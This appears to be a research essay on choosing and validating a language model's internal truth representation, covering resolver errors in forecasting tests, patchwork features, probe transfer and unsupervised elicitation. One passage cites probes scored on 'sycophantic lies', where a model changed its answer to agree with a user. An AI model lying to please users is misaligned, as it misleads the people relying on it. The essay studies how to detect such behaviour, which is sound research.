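Suppose that candidate A is right in a share p of its disagreements with candidate B, and that the resolver declares the wrong outcome in a share e of them, regardless of who is right. A gets credit when it is right and the resolver is too, or when both are wrong:

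apparent p = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e

With p = 0.7 and e = 0.1, this is 0.63 + 0.03 = 0.66. Subtracting 0.5 from both sides shows what the errors do to A's advantage:

apparent p − 0.5 = (1 − 2e) × (p − 0.5)

An error rate of 10% therefore removes 20% of the advantage. The table uses the earlier sample-size formula, with the same 5% false-alarm risk and 80% power.

| Wrong outcomes among disagreements | Apparent p | Disagreements needed |
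|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.70 | 37 |
| 5% | 0.68 | 46 |
| 10% | 0.66 | 59 |
| 20% | 0.62 | 106 |
| 30% | 0.58 | 240 |

If the candidates disagree on 5% of questions, an error rate of 10% raises the number of questions needed from 740 to 1,180. But the test still tends to favor the better candidate, and adding questions still makes the result more reliable.

The resolver's error rate matters on the questions where the candidates disagree, and it may be much higher there than overall. Suppose a resolver gets 20 of 1,000 questions wrong and the candidates disagree on 50. If the errors are spread evenly, only one falls among those 50, a rate of 2%. But vague wording can cause both disagreements and errors, and if half of the errors fall among the 50, the rate is 20%.

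Wrong outcomes also hurt confident candidates the most. A candidate that gives 0.99 to an event that really happens loses 6.64 bits if the resolver declares that it didn't. If the tester has measured the error rate, it makes sense to score each candidate on the probability that the resolver will *declare* a yes. For a forecast q, this is

(1 − e)q + e(1 − q)

At e = 0.05, the forecast of 0.99 becomes 0.941, and the wrong declaration costs 4.08 bits.

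### Biased errors can pick the wrong winner

Suppose adjudicators always recognize outcomes that informed people expected, but miss a share b of the surprises and declare the expected answer instead. If the model-belief candidate is right in 70% of its disagreements with the current-belief candidate, it will appear to be right in a share 0.7 × (1 − b) of them. That share is 63% when b is 0.1, and falls below half when b is more than 2/7, or about 29%.

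At b = 0.4, the model-belief candidate appears to win only 42% of the disagreements. The current-belief candidate would be ahead about 84% of the time after 50 disagreements and about 99% of the time after 200, so collecting more questions makes the tester more confident in the wrong candidate.

A few errors that lean one way can make the wrong candidate win. If the candidates disagree on 5% of questions, the model-belief candidate alone is right on 3.5% of all questions. A resolver that gets 40% of those wrong declares the wrong outcome on 1.4% of all questions. So a resolver that is right 98.6% of the time can pick the wrong winner, whereas random errors on 10% of questions usually would not. High overall accuracy is therefore little reassurance unless the tester also knows which way the errors lean.

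There is some reason to suspect that UMA's votes are biased. After the suit ruling, one prominent trader complained that UMA's penalties encourage holders to vote with the perceived majority instead of on the facts (Cryptonewz, 2025). If so, the vote works like reciprocal scoring, in which people do best by predicting one another's answers. Sealing the votes prevents direct copying, but voters can still guess what others will choose. UMA's co-founder rejected claims of manipulation. The suit case is poor evidence that voters defer to informed opinion, since they overruled the BBC and Reuters and may have been following their own precedent.

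AI resolvers can be biased toward "no". One question in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* was whether the US Treasury would add at least five people or organizations linked to Venezuela to its sanctions list. The Gemini agents resolved it incorrectly because they took a lack of search results as evidence that nothing had happened. Events that get little coverage are the hardest for such agents to rule out. Since informed people usually expect things to stay as they are, a resolver with this bias would tend to favor the current-belief candidate.

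A resolver's errors can also favor the model under test. If the resolver is a language model that learned from similar text, it may misread an event in the same way as the tested model, and its errors would then support that model's mistaken belief. In Kota's experiment, the correlations between the errors of models from three different companies ranged from 0.53 to 0.69. Turtel and colleagues never showed the forecasts to the language model that resolved their training questions, and they argue that its mistakes therefore add only noise. Hiding the forecasts stops the resolver from copying them, but the two models may still make the same errors.

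### When the outcome is a scientific result

The first result of an experiment is often wrong, even though an experiment may seem to settle a question more firmly than a vote does. By common standards, a study detects a real effect 80% of the time and reports a nonexistent one 5% of the time. If laboratories test 100 hypotheses and 20 are true, they will find 16 of the real effects, miss four and report four that don't exist, so eight of the 100 outcomes will be wrong.

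Letting a replication overrule the original result helps only a little. If other laboratories repeat the 20 positive experiments to the same standards, about 13 replications will succeed and seven will fail. About three of the seven failures will be real effects that the second laboratory missed. Going by the second result alone would therefore reduce the expected number of wrong outcomes among the 20 from 4 to 3.4. Combining the measurements from both laboratories is better.

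These errors are mostly random. A more serious problem arises when researchers choose the analysis after seeing the data. If a result looks wrong, they may exclude some measurements or try another statistical method, and stop when the answer looks right. This pulls the outcomes toward what the field already believes, as a biased adjudicator would. The tester can guard against this by choosing the analysis before the experiment and having someone else run it on the raw data.

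The rule also has to specify which version of a result counts. Polymarket Guide's *All Precedents* describes disputes over outcomes proposed from preliminary data before the source finalizes it, as in NASCAR races. In science, a replicated result is a better test than the first published one, just as a revised growth figure is better than the first estimate, but replication may take years. The tester could score the candidates on both the early and later results and see whether the same one wins.

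### Which remedies work?

The low dispute rates for price feeds and financial data suggest that numerical criteria reduce disputes, but people can still manipulate the number itself. Mahrous and Di Pietro cite a study that found traders manipulating the settlement of Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contracts, though not the fifteen-minute ones. A precise rule can also differ from the question people think they are answering. A contributor to *Ambiguity in Prediction Market Resolution Is Harmful* notes that Metaculus questions sometimes resolve against the fairly clear answer because of a technicality. The tester should therefore put the full rule in the prompt, not just the headline question, so that the candidates are tested on the same statement the resolver judges.

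Among otherwise comparable Polymarket questions, those with a clause for unusual cases had 3.8 times the odds of a dispute. Mahrous and Di Pietro suggest that question writers add these clauses when they expect trouble. Among questions with at least one such clause, those that covered more cases had fewer disputes. A tester who finds that a question needs a clause should probably cover every foreseeable case or choose another question.

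Using several resolvers helps only to the extent that their errors are independent. Three independent resolvers, each right 82% of the time, would reach 91% by majority vote. Kota's weighted vote gained just one percentage point over the best single model, because the models tended to fail on the same questions. Accuracy fell to about 76% when the models debated, because some switched from correct answers to wrong ones that other models had stated confidently. Each resolver should therefore record an answer before seeing the others' answers, and ideally they should work from different evidence.

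Agreement still helps decide which questions need a person. When Kota's three models agreed and were highly confident, they were right 97.9% of the time, but this covered only 47% of the questions. For a truth-feature test, it makes more sense to have people check every disagreement between the candidates, however confident the AI resolvers are. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, careful resolution by hand took an average of 13 minutes per question. At that rate, 37 disagreements take about eight hours, which is little compared with months of waiting. Rechecking only the surprising outcomes would miss mistakes that fit the tester's expectations.

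The tester should hide market prices and human forecasts, as well as the candidates' forecasts, from the people who decide what happened, because prices and human forecasts would show them the prevailing belief. They may already hold that belief, so the tester should also check whether the errors that were later corrected leaned toward it.

### What happens when ambiguous questions are dropped?

Dropping questions at random only makes the test longer. If 9% of questions drop out, the tester needs about 813 instead of 740. But annulment is unlikely to be random. Metaculus annuls a question when events overturn one of its assumptions, and people often fail to foresee such events.

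Suppose the model-belief candidate is right in 70 of 100 disagreements, all with surprising outcomes, and the current-belief candidate is right in the other 30, all with expected outcomes. If adjudicators annul half of the surprising outcomes as unclear and none of the expected ones, the score becomes 35 to 30. The model-belief candidate's share falls from 70% to 54%, and the number of disagreements needed to tell the candidates apart rises from 37 to more than 1,000. If they annul 60% of the surprising outcomes, the score is 28 to 30 and the wrong candidate leads, even though every declared outcome is correct.

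Checking the wording before sealing the forecasts prevents some of these problems. If questions become unclear later, the tester can check whether resolving them differently could change the verdict. Suppose candidate A wins 26 of 37 clear disagreements and three more are ambiguous. If all three went to B, A would have 26 of 40. A fair coin gives at least 26 heads in 40 flips about 4% of the time, so the result would still meet the 5% standard. With five ambiguous disagreements, A would have 26 of 42 if all five went to B. A fair coin does at least that well about 8% of the time, so the verdict would depend on how someone resolved the unclear cases.

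## Does a feature chosen on questions that resolve hold on questions that never will?

Good adjudication helps only with questions that resolve, but people would also like to know what a model represents as true on questions that no event will ever settle. Herrmann and Levinstein give free will and string theory as examples, and note that we can't include such claims in an accuracy test because nobody has the answers. A tester who chooses a feature using questions about river levels and elections, then reads it on claims about free will, is assuming that it tracks the same thing in both cases.

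### Is there a fact to track?

Questions that never resolve differ in why they don't, and in whether there is an answer at all.

| Kind | Example | Is there a fact? | Closest thing we can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far future | Will this bridge be standing in the year 2500? | Yes, or there will be | Bridges over shorter periods |
| Counterfactual | Would the town have flooded if the dam had stayed shut? | Often | Simulations and randomized trials |
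| Lost past | Did the river flood on May 1, 1200? | Yes | Past events for which new evidence turns up |
| Unobservable | Is string theory correct? | Yes, on most views | The theory's observable predictions |
| Conceptual | Do humans have free will? | Disputed | Mathematical claims that someone later proves |
| Normative | Should the state restrict gun ownership? | Disputed | Factual claims that people use to argue for an answer |

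A counterfactual has a definite answer if the causes determine one. If a flood would have depended on whether a log happened to jam under a bridge, there may be only a probability that it would have happened. We can sometimes estimate the average of many counterfactuals even though we can't observe any single one. If 30% of 500 randomly chosen patients relapse with a drug and 50% of another 500 relapse without it, the drug prevents relapse in roughly one patient in five, but we can't say which of the treated patients would have relapsed without it.

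It is unclear what it even means for an answer to a normative question to be correct. Moral realists think some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone believes, in which case a truth feature could be right or wrong about gun ownership. If they are mistaken, the feature can only represent an attitude, perhaps the model's own, and no experiment could show it to be accurate.

We know the right score for a few unresolvable questions. Nobody has any evidence about whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, so a good feature should give 0.5 to the claim that it is even. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest using claims like this to check calibration. The check rules out a feature that gives 0.9, but not one that follows informed opinion, because informed people have no view on the matter.

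### Truth where we can check, opinion elsewhere

In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue". An object is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it by then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two claims disagree about the emeralds that nobody has examined by that date.

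A truth feature could have the same defect. A *patchwork feature*, for example, would match the model's belief on every question that will resolve and informed opinion on every question that won't. It would give the same probability as the model-belief candidate on every question that resolves, so no number of outcomes could distinguish the two. This is the perfect aliasing that Jayabahu studied, with resolvable questions in place of the ally trials. Jayabahu could distinguish the candidates by adding rival trials with known answers, but questions that never resolve have no known answers to add.

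We can rule out some patchworks without using outcomes. Herrmann and Levinstein list properties that match truth on any usable data set, such as being true and easy to verify online. A feature for that property would fail the negation check because it would classify both "the number of stars is even" and "the number of stars is odd" as false. But a patchwork that tracks human opinion on questions that never resolve would pass, as features for human opinion generally do.

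Another check compares a feature's answers on questions that resolve with its answers on questions that never will. Suppose informed people are 90% sure that the river has not risen above four meters in the past thousand years, while the model gives an 80% probability that a core drilled next month will contain mud from a flood that high in that period. The patchwork takes the first probability from opinion and the second from the model's belief. The two claims can't both be true, so their probabilities should add up to at most 100%, but the patchwork's add up to 170%. The check works only when the unresolvable claim has a consequence that we could test, and claims about free will or gun ownership may have none.

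### Would a model contain a patchwork?

The main argument against a feature holding only on questions that resolve is simplicity. Whether anyone learns a river's height depends on whether somebody installed a gauge, which has nothing to do with rainfall or the slope of the valley. A model can use the same calculation for rivers with and without gauges. A separate rule for ungauged rivers would add complexity without any benefit.

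Goodman had an answer to the objection that "green" is simpler than "grue". If we also define "bleen" by swapping the colors in the definition of "grue", we can define "green" in terms of grue, bleen and the date, so which word looks simpler depends on the vocabulary we start with. Simplicity is less arbitrary in a model, because its weights determine which properties take little work to compute, though somebody would have to examine the weights to find out which ones.

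A related argument is that models may use one mechanism for all claims. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) describes a proposal by Joshi and colleagues that models learn to group the writers of their training text into truthful and untruthful personas. A writer who is careful about rivers is probably careful about medieval history too, so a single signal for careful writers would be useful to the model on every subject.

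The opposing argument is that a feature chosen on questions that resolve may not hold on the rest, because training rewards predicting text whether or not the text is true. Working out who won an election helps a model predict news reports, because the reports reveal the winner. For essays on free will, it helps to represent what essayists tend to say, and nothing in the text penalizes the model if they are wrong. A single feature that represents what careful writers will eventually say could serve both purposes. That feature would match the truth when outcomes are published, but otherwise it would match opinion.

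This is the later-belief candidate, and it greatly weakens the simplicity argument because it behaves like a patchwork without needing a list of exceptions or a switch between two rules. The single mechanism for careful authors doesn't rule it out either, because a careful author writing about free will can only report what careful people think.

A probe may also pick up a mixture of several directions, as *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) points out. Suppose a probe adds a truth signal to an opinion signal. On a question where the model has good evidence, the truth signal might be +3 and the opinion signal −1, so the total of +2 has the same sign as the truth signal. On a question with almost no evidence, the signals might be +0.2 and −1, so the total of −0.8 has the same sign as the opinion signal. Questions that never resolve often leave little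 evidence, so a mixed probe would tend to fail on them.

I don't expect a model to contain a patchwork as artificial as grue, but these two seem quite likely, and future outcomes do little to rule them out.

### Uniformity

Herrmann and Levinstein set four requirements for a belief-like representation. It should be accurate, coherent, used by the model, and *uniform*, which means that we can decode it in the same way whatever the subject. Uniformity comes in degrees, from a single direction at one layer that encodes truth for every sentence to a direction that changes even within a narrow subject. They expect real models to lie somewhere in between.

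They defend the requirement on practical grounds. A model might track truth differently in different subjects and still have beliefs in some sense, but we wouldn't know where to look for those beliefs on a new subject. They would accept a more complicated rule, such as reading complex sentences at later layers, as long as it worked across many subjects.

A researcher can test uniformity by training a probe on one subject, freezing it and scoring it on another. The test needs a baseline that sees only the wording, as a control. In *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), a baseline of this kind was trained on statements comparing two numbers and was right on 49% of statements about Spanish translations. Probes trained on the same comparisons were right on 97%, so they had learned something beyond wording. But when training used only "larger than" and testing used "smaller than", the baseline was right 0%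 of the time, the probe on a 13-billion-parameter model 7%, and the probe on a 70-billion-parameter model 55%. The smaller model's probe may have learned little more than which numbers tend to come first in a true sentence.

The other control is to use the same probe throughout. When Jayabahu refitted the probe for each of 14 system prompts, the scores varied so widely that uniformity seemed to fail drastically. But a single frozen probe never scored below 0.875 on the same trials.

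If a feature works in 20 out of 20 randomly chosen subjects, we can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than 14% of the subjects we were choosing from. But all of those subjects had answers we could check, so we still wouldn't know whether the feature works on questions that never resolve.

### How well do truth probes transfer?

In early results, a probe's accuracy on new kinds of task depended far more on the variety of its training data than on the quantity. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a probe on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. It was 82% accurate on new questions from that set but 54% on eight other data sets, where guessing gives 50%. They then trained probes on 41 data sets covering 14 kinds of task. On three kinds of task new to the probes, accuracy rose to about 70%, compared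 with 65% for asking the model directly. Training on ten examples from each data set worked about as well as training on 800.

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, were more pessimistic. They trained probes to predict whether a model's own answer was correct, a slightly different target from whether a statement is true. Probes for three sets of general-knowledge questions transferred between those sets, but probes for biology and mathematics mostly did not transfer. Most pairs of probe directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5. Neither a probe trained on six tasks at once nor any weighted combination of the six separate probes worked well on the seventh. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) found even less overlap across science, biology and TruthfulQA questions, with no pair of directions having a cosine similarity above 0.31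 in any of five models.

Ying and colleagues argue that a general truth direction may exist even when cosines are low and transfer fails, because a probe trained on one subject may not find it. They tested Llama 3.3 70B on five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts within fiction and ethical judgments. A probe trained on any one of them worked well on the others. The same probes scored only about 0.55, where 0.5 is chance, on sycophantic lies, in which the model had changed its answer to agree with a user. But a probe trained on everything together did well on all of them, including sycophantic lies.

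They also explain why the cosine can mislead. The model's activations have 8,192 dimensions but vary mainly along fewer than 100, so two probes can point in very different directions and still give nearly the same scores. Their alternative weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it:

similarity = (aᵀΣb) / √((aᵀΣa) × (bᵀΣb))

Here a and b are the two probes' weights and Σ is the covariance of the activations in the test data. The result is the correlation between the two probes' scores on that data. It explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. It can't predict transfer to questions about free will, because one of the two probes has to be trained on labeled examples of the subject being tested.

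The result on ethics is weak evidence that truth features extend to normative questions, because a feature for informed opinion would transfer perfectly to the same labels. The ethical labels record behavior that people generally recognize as right, such as giving a jury correct information. The same problem applies to the other four kinds of statements, since people agree about the answers to nearly all of them.

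The general direction also does badly on Herrmann and Levinstein's requirement that the model use the representation. Ying and colleagues pushed the activations of a smaller Llama model along various truth directions while it answered factual questions. Most of the subject-specific directions slightly increased the model's preference for correct answers, while the general direction slightly reduced it. The effects were small, but they suggest that the model may not rely on the direction that works on the most subjects.

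Transfer can also fail when a question takes more steps to answer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* found that a probe trained on single facts about cities worked on negated facts and on pairs of facts, but did much worse on statements that required counting the cities in a longer list. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on lists of five scored 0.82. The model therefore represented the information, but the transferred probe missed most of it. A question about what would have happened without a dam surely takes more steps than counting five cities, so transfer may fail there too.

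How well a probe transfers to new data also depends on the model, so good transfer in one model may not carry over to another. Kazei compared probes with a baseline that always gives the more common answer. On a Llama model, probes moved to a new data set kept 81% of their advantage over this baseline, but on Gemma and Qwen models the moved probes did worse than the baseline on average.

### When something stands out more than truth

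Canavan and colleagues gave each method a hard set of questions without labels and, for some methods, an easy set with labels. Choosing a feature on resolved questions (the easy set) and applying it to unresolvable ones (the hard set) has the same structure.

The experiments used Llama 3.1 models and two groups of methods. Some methods prompt the model, either directly or with examples that the model itself has labeled over several rounds (*bootstrapped* prompting). The others are probes, including contrast-consistent search, a probe along the direction in which the "Yes" and "No" texts differ most, and a supervised probe trained only on comparisons of numbers.

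One group of data sets contained a distraction that might stand out more than truth:

- **School mathematics.** Each problem came with one correct and one incorrect solution. The researchers added a professor's opinion that agreed with one of them at random, and most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually cost less than 5 points and a change of tense less than 2.
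- **Political claims.** Each statement from a fact-checking site had one label for accuracy and another for political leaning, and the two were uncorrelated. When the prompt asked whether the statement was accurate, nearly every method gave answers that matched its political leaning better. Only combinations of many probes avoided this.
- **Comments on news sites.** When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, every method except bootstrapped prompting followed toxicity about as closely or more closely.

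The political result is the most worrying for normative questions. If a feature can track political leaning instead of accuracy on claims that a fact-checker has settled, it could easily do the same on questions about gun ownership, where no fact-checker can reveal the mistake.

Canavan and colleagues tested normative claims directly by mixing the math solutions with liberal and conservative opinions. A good method should give correct solutions high scores, wrong solutions low scores and the opinions something in between. They measured this by the share of the total variation in scores that came from the mathematics:

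relative confidence = ½M / (½M + ½P + ¼d²)

M is the variance of the scores on mathematics, P is the variance on politics, and d is the difference between the two averages. If half the mathematical solutions score +1, the other half score −1 and every political opinion scores 0, the relative confidence is 100%. If the opinions are also split evenly between +1 and −1, it is 50%. Some methods ranked correct solutions above wrong ones more than 80% of the time, but every method without access to the correct labels had a relative confidence below 60%.

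The methods failed for different reasons. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a companion post, explains that some had only learned to tell mathematics from politics, while bootstrapped prompting marked all the liberal answers as correct. Those answers are consistent and confident, so on a purely political data set the scores would not have revealed a problem. The researchers acknowledge that the mixture is artificial. An intermediate score is also not obviously right for every normative claim, since few people would want 0.5 for "torturing people for fun is wrong".

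They also tried combining the easy labels with the unsupervised search. One version trains a probe to do well on the number comparisons and, at the same time, to satisfy contrast-consistent search on the hard questions. Another starts with 128 or 256 probes and weights each by its performance on the number comparisons:

weight ∝ e^((score − 0.5) / 0.1)

A probe that scores 0.9 on the number comparisons gets about 55 times the weight of one that scores 0.5. This weighting is close to choosing candidates by their record on resolved questions. The combinations sometimes beat the other methods, as on the political claims, but none did so reliably. Number comparisons are a narrow basis for choosing, and Liu and colleagues' results suggest a more varied set might do better.

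Results were more encouraging in a further test, where the methods had to rank safe sequences of computer commands above malicious ones after seeing a training set in which at least 99% of the sequences were safe. The supervised probe, which had learned only from comparisons of numbers, scored 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter model, where no other method exceeded 0.75, but only 0.67 on the 8-billion-parameter model. Truth features may therefore transfer better in larger models, although this evidence comes from one task and two models.

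### The nearest available tests

A tester could choose a candidate using questions on some subjects, such as weather, sport and elections, and check whether it also beats the other candidates on another, such as chemistry. With six subjects, the tester can repeat this six times, holding back a different subject each time. If each subject needs the usual 37 disagreements between candidates, the whole test needs 222, or about 4,440 questions at a disagreement rate of 5%. Some subjects should be politically charged but still resolvable, such as whether crime will fall in a city after it changes its gun laws. A feature that gives each party's supporters the answer they hope for would do badly on these. The test doesn't check whether the feature behaves the same way on questions that will never resolve.

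**A tester can choose a feature on short horizons and check it on long ones.** With a vintage model whose training data ends in 1930, the tester could choose a candidate on events of 1931 and check it on events of 1980. Any feature will probably become less accurate over such a distance, so the tester should also check which value its forecasts drift toward. Suppose that events of a certain kind happen 20% of the time, but informed people in 1930 gave them a probability of 60%. If the feature only loses information with distance, its forecasts should drift toward 20%. If it increasingly reflects the opinion of 1930, they should drift toward 60%. If the trend continues, the result is some evidence about how the feature would do on questions about the year 2500, but not on questions such as whether people have free will.

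A tester could use questions that people once thought unanswerable. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that we would never learn the chemical composition of the stars. Within 25 years, physicists were identifying elements in the sun from its light. For a model trained only on text up to 1930, the tester could ask about the far side of the moon, which a spacecraft first photographed in 1959, or whether the ancestors of living people had children with Neanderthals, which ancient DNA settled in 2010.

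These questions are the most useful of the three because a patchwork has to depend on something inside the model, which can reflect whether a question looks resolvable but not whether it will resolve. In 1930 these questions looked impossible to resolve, so a patchwork should have fallen back on the opinion of the time, and the outcomes can now provide evidence against it.

There are few such questions, and a model would have to encode more about them than people knew in 1930, which may be beyond today's small vintage models. They are also an unusual sample, because the events they concern left physical traces that a later instrument could detect, and the flood of May 1, 1200 may have left none. Normative questions have no equivalent test. Scoring a candidate on later moral opinion, which has changed enormously on slavery, would reward it for predicting what people will believe, much as reciprocal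 scoring does.

A tester can compare the winner with opinion on the unresolvable questions, which requires no outcomes. Suppose the winner disagrees with the current-belief candidate on 5% of resolvable questions, but on none of 2,000 questions about counterfactuals and the lost past. We would see this from a patchwork that tracks truth on resolvable questions and opinion on the rest, but also from an honest model that has nothing to add to what historians think. The tester should therefore include questions on which the model has evidence that people have overlooked. If the winner still disagrees with opinion on 5% of the unresolvable questions, it isn't merely copying the current-belief candidate. It could still be following some other group's opinion, as bootstrapped prompting did when it marked every liberal answer correct.
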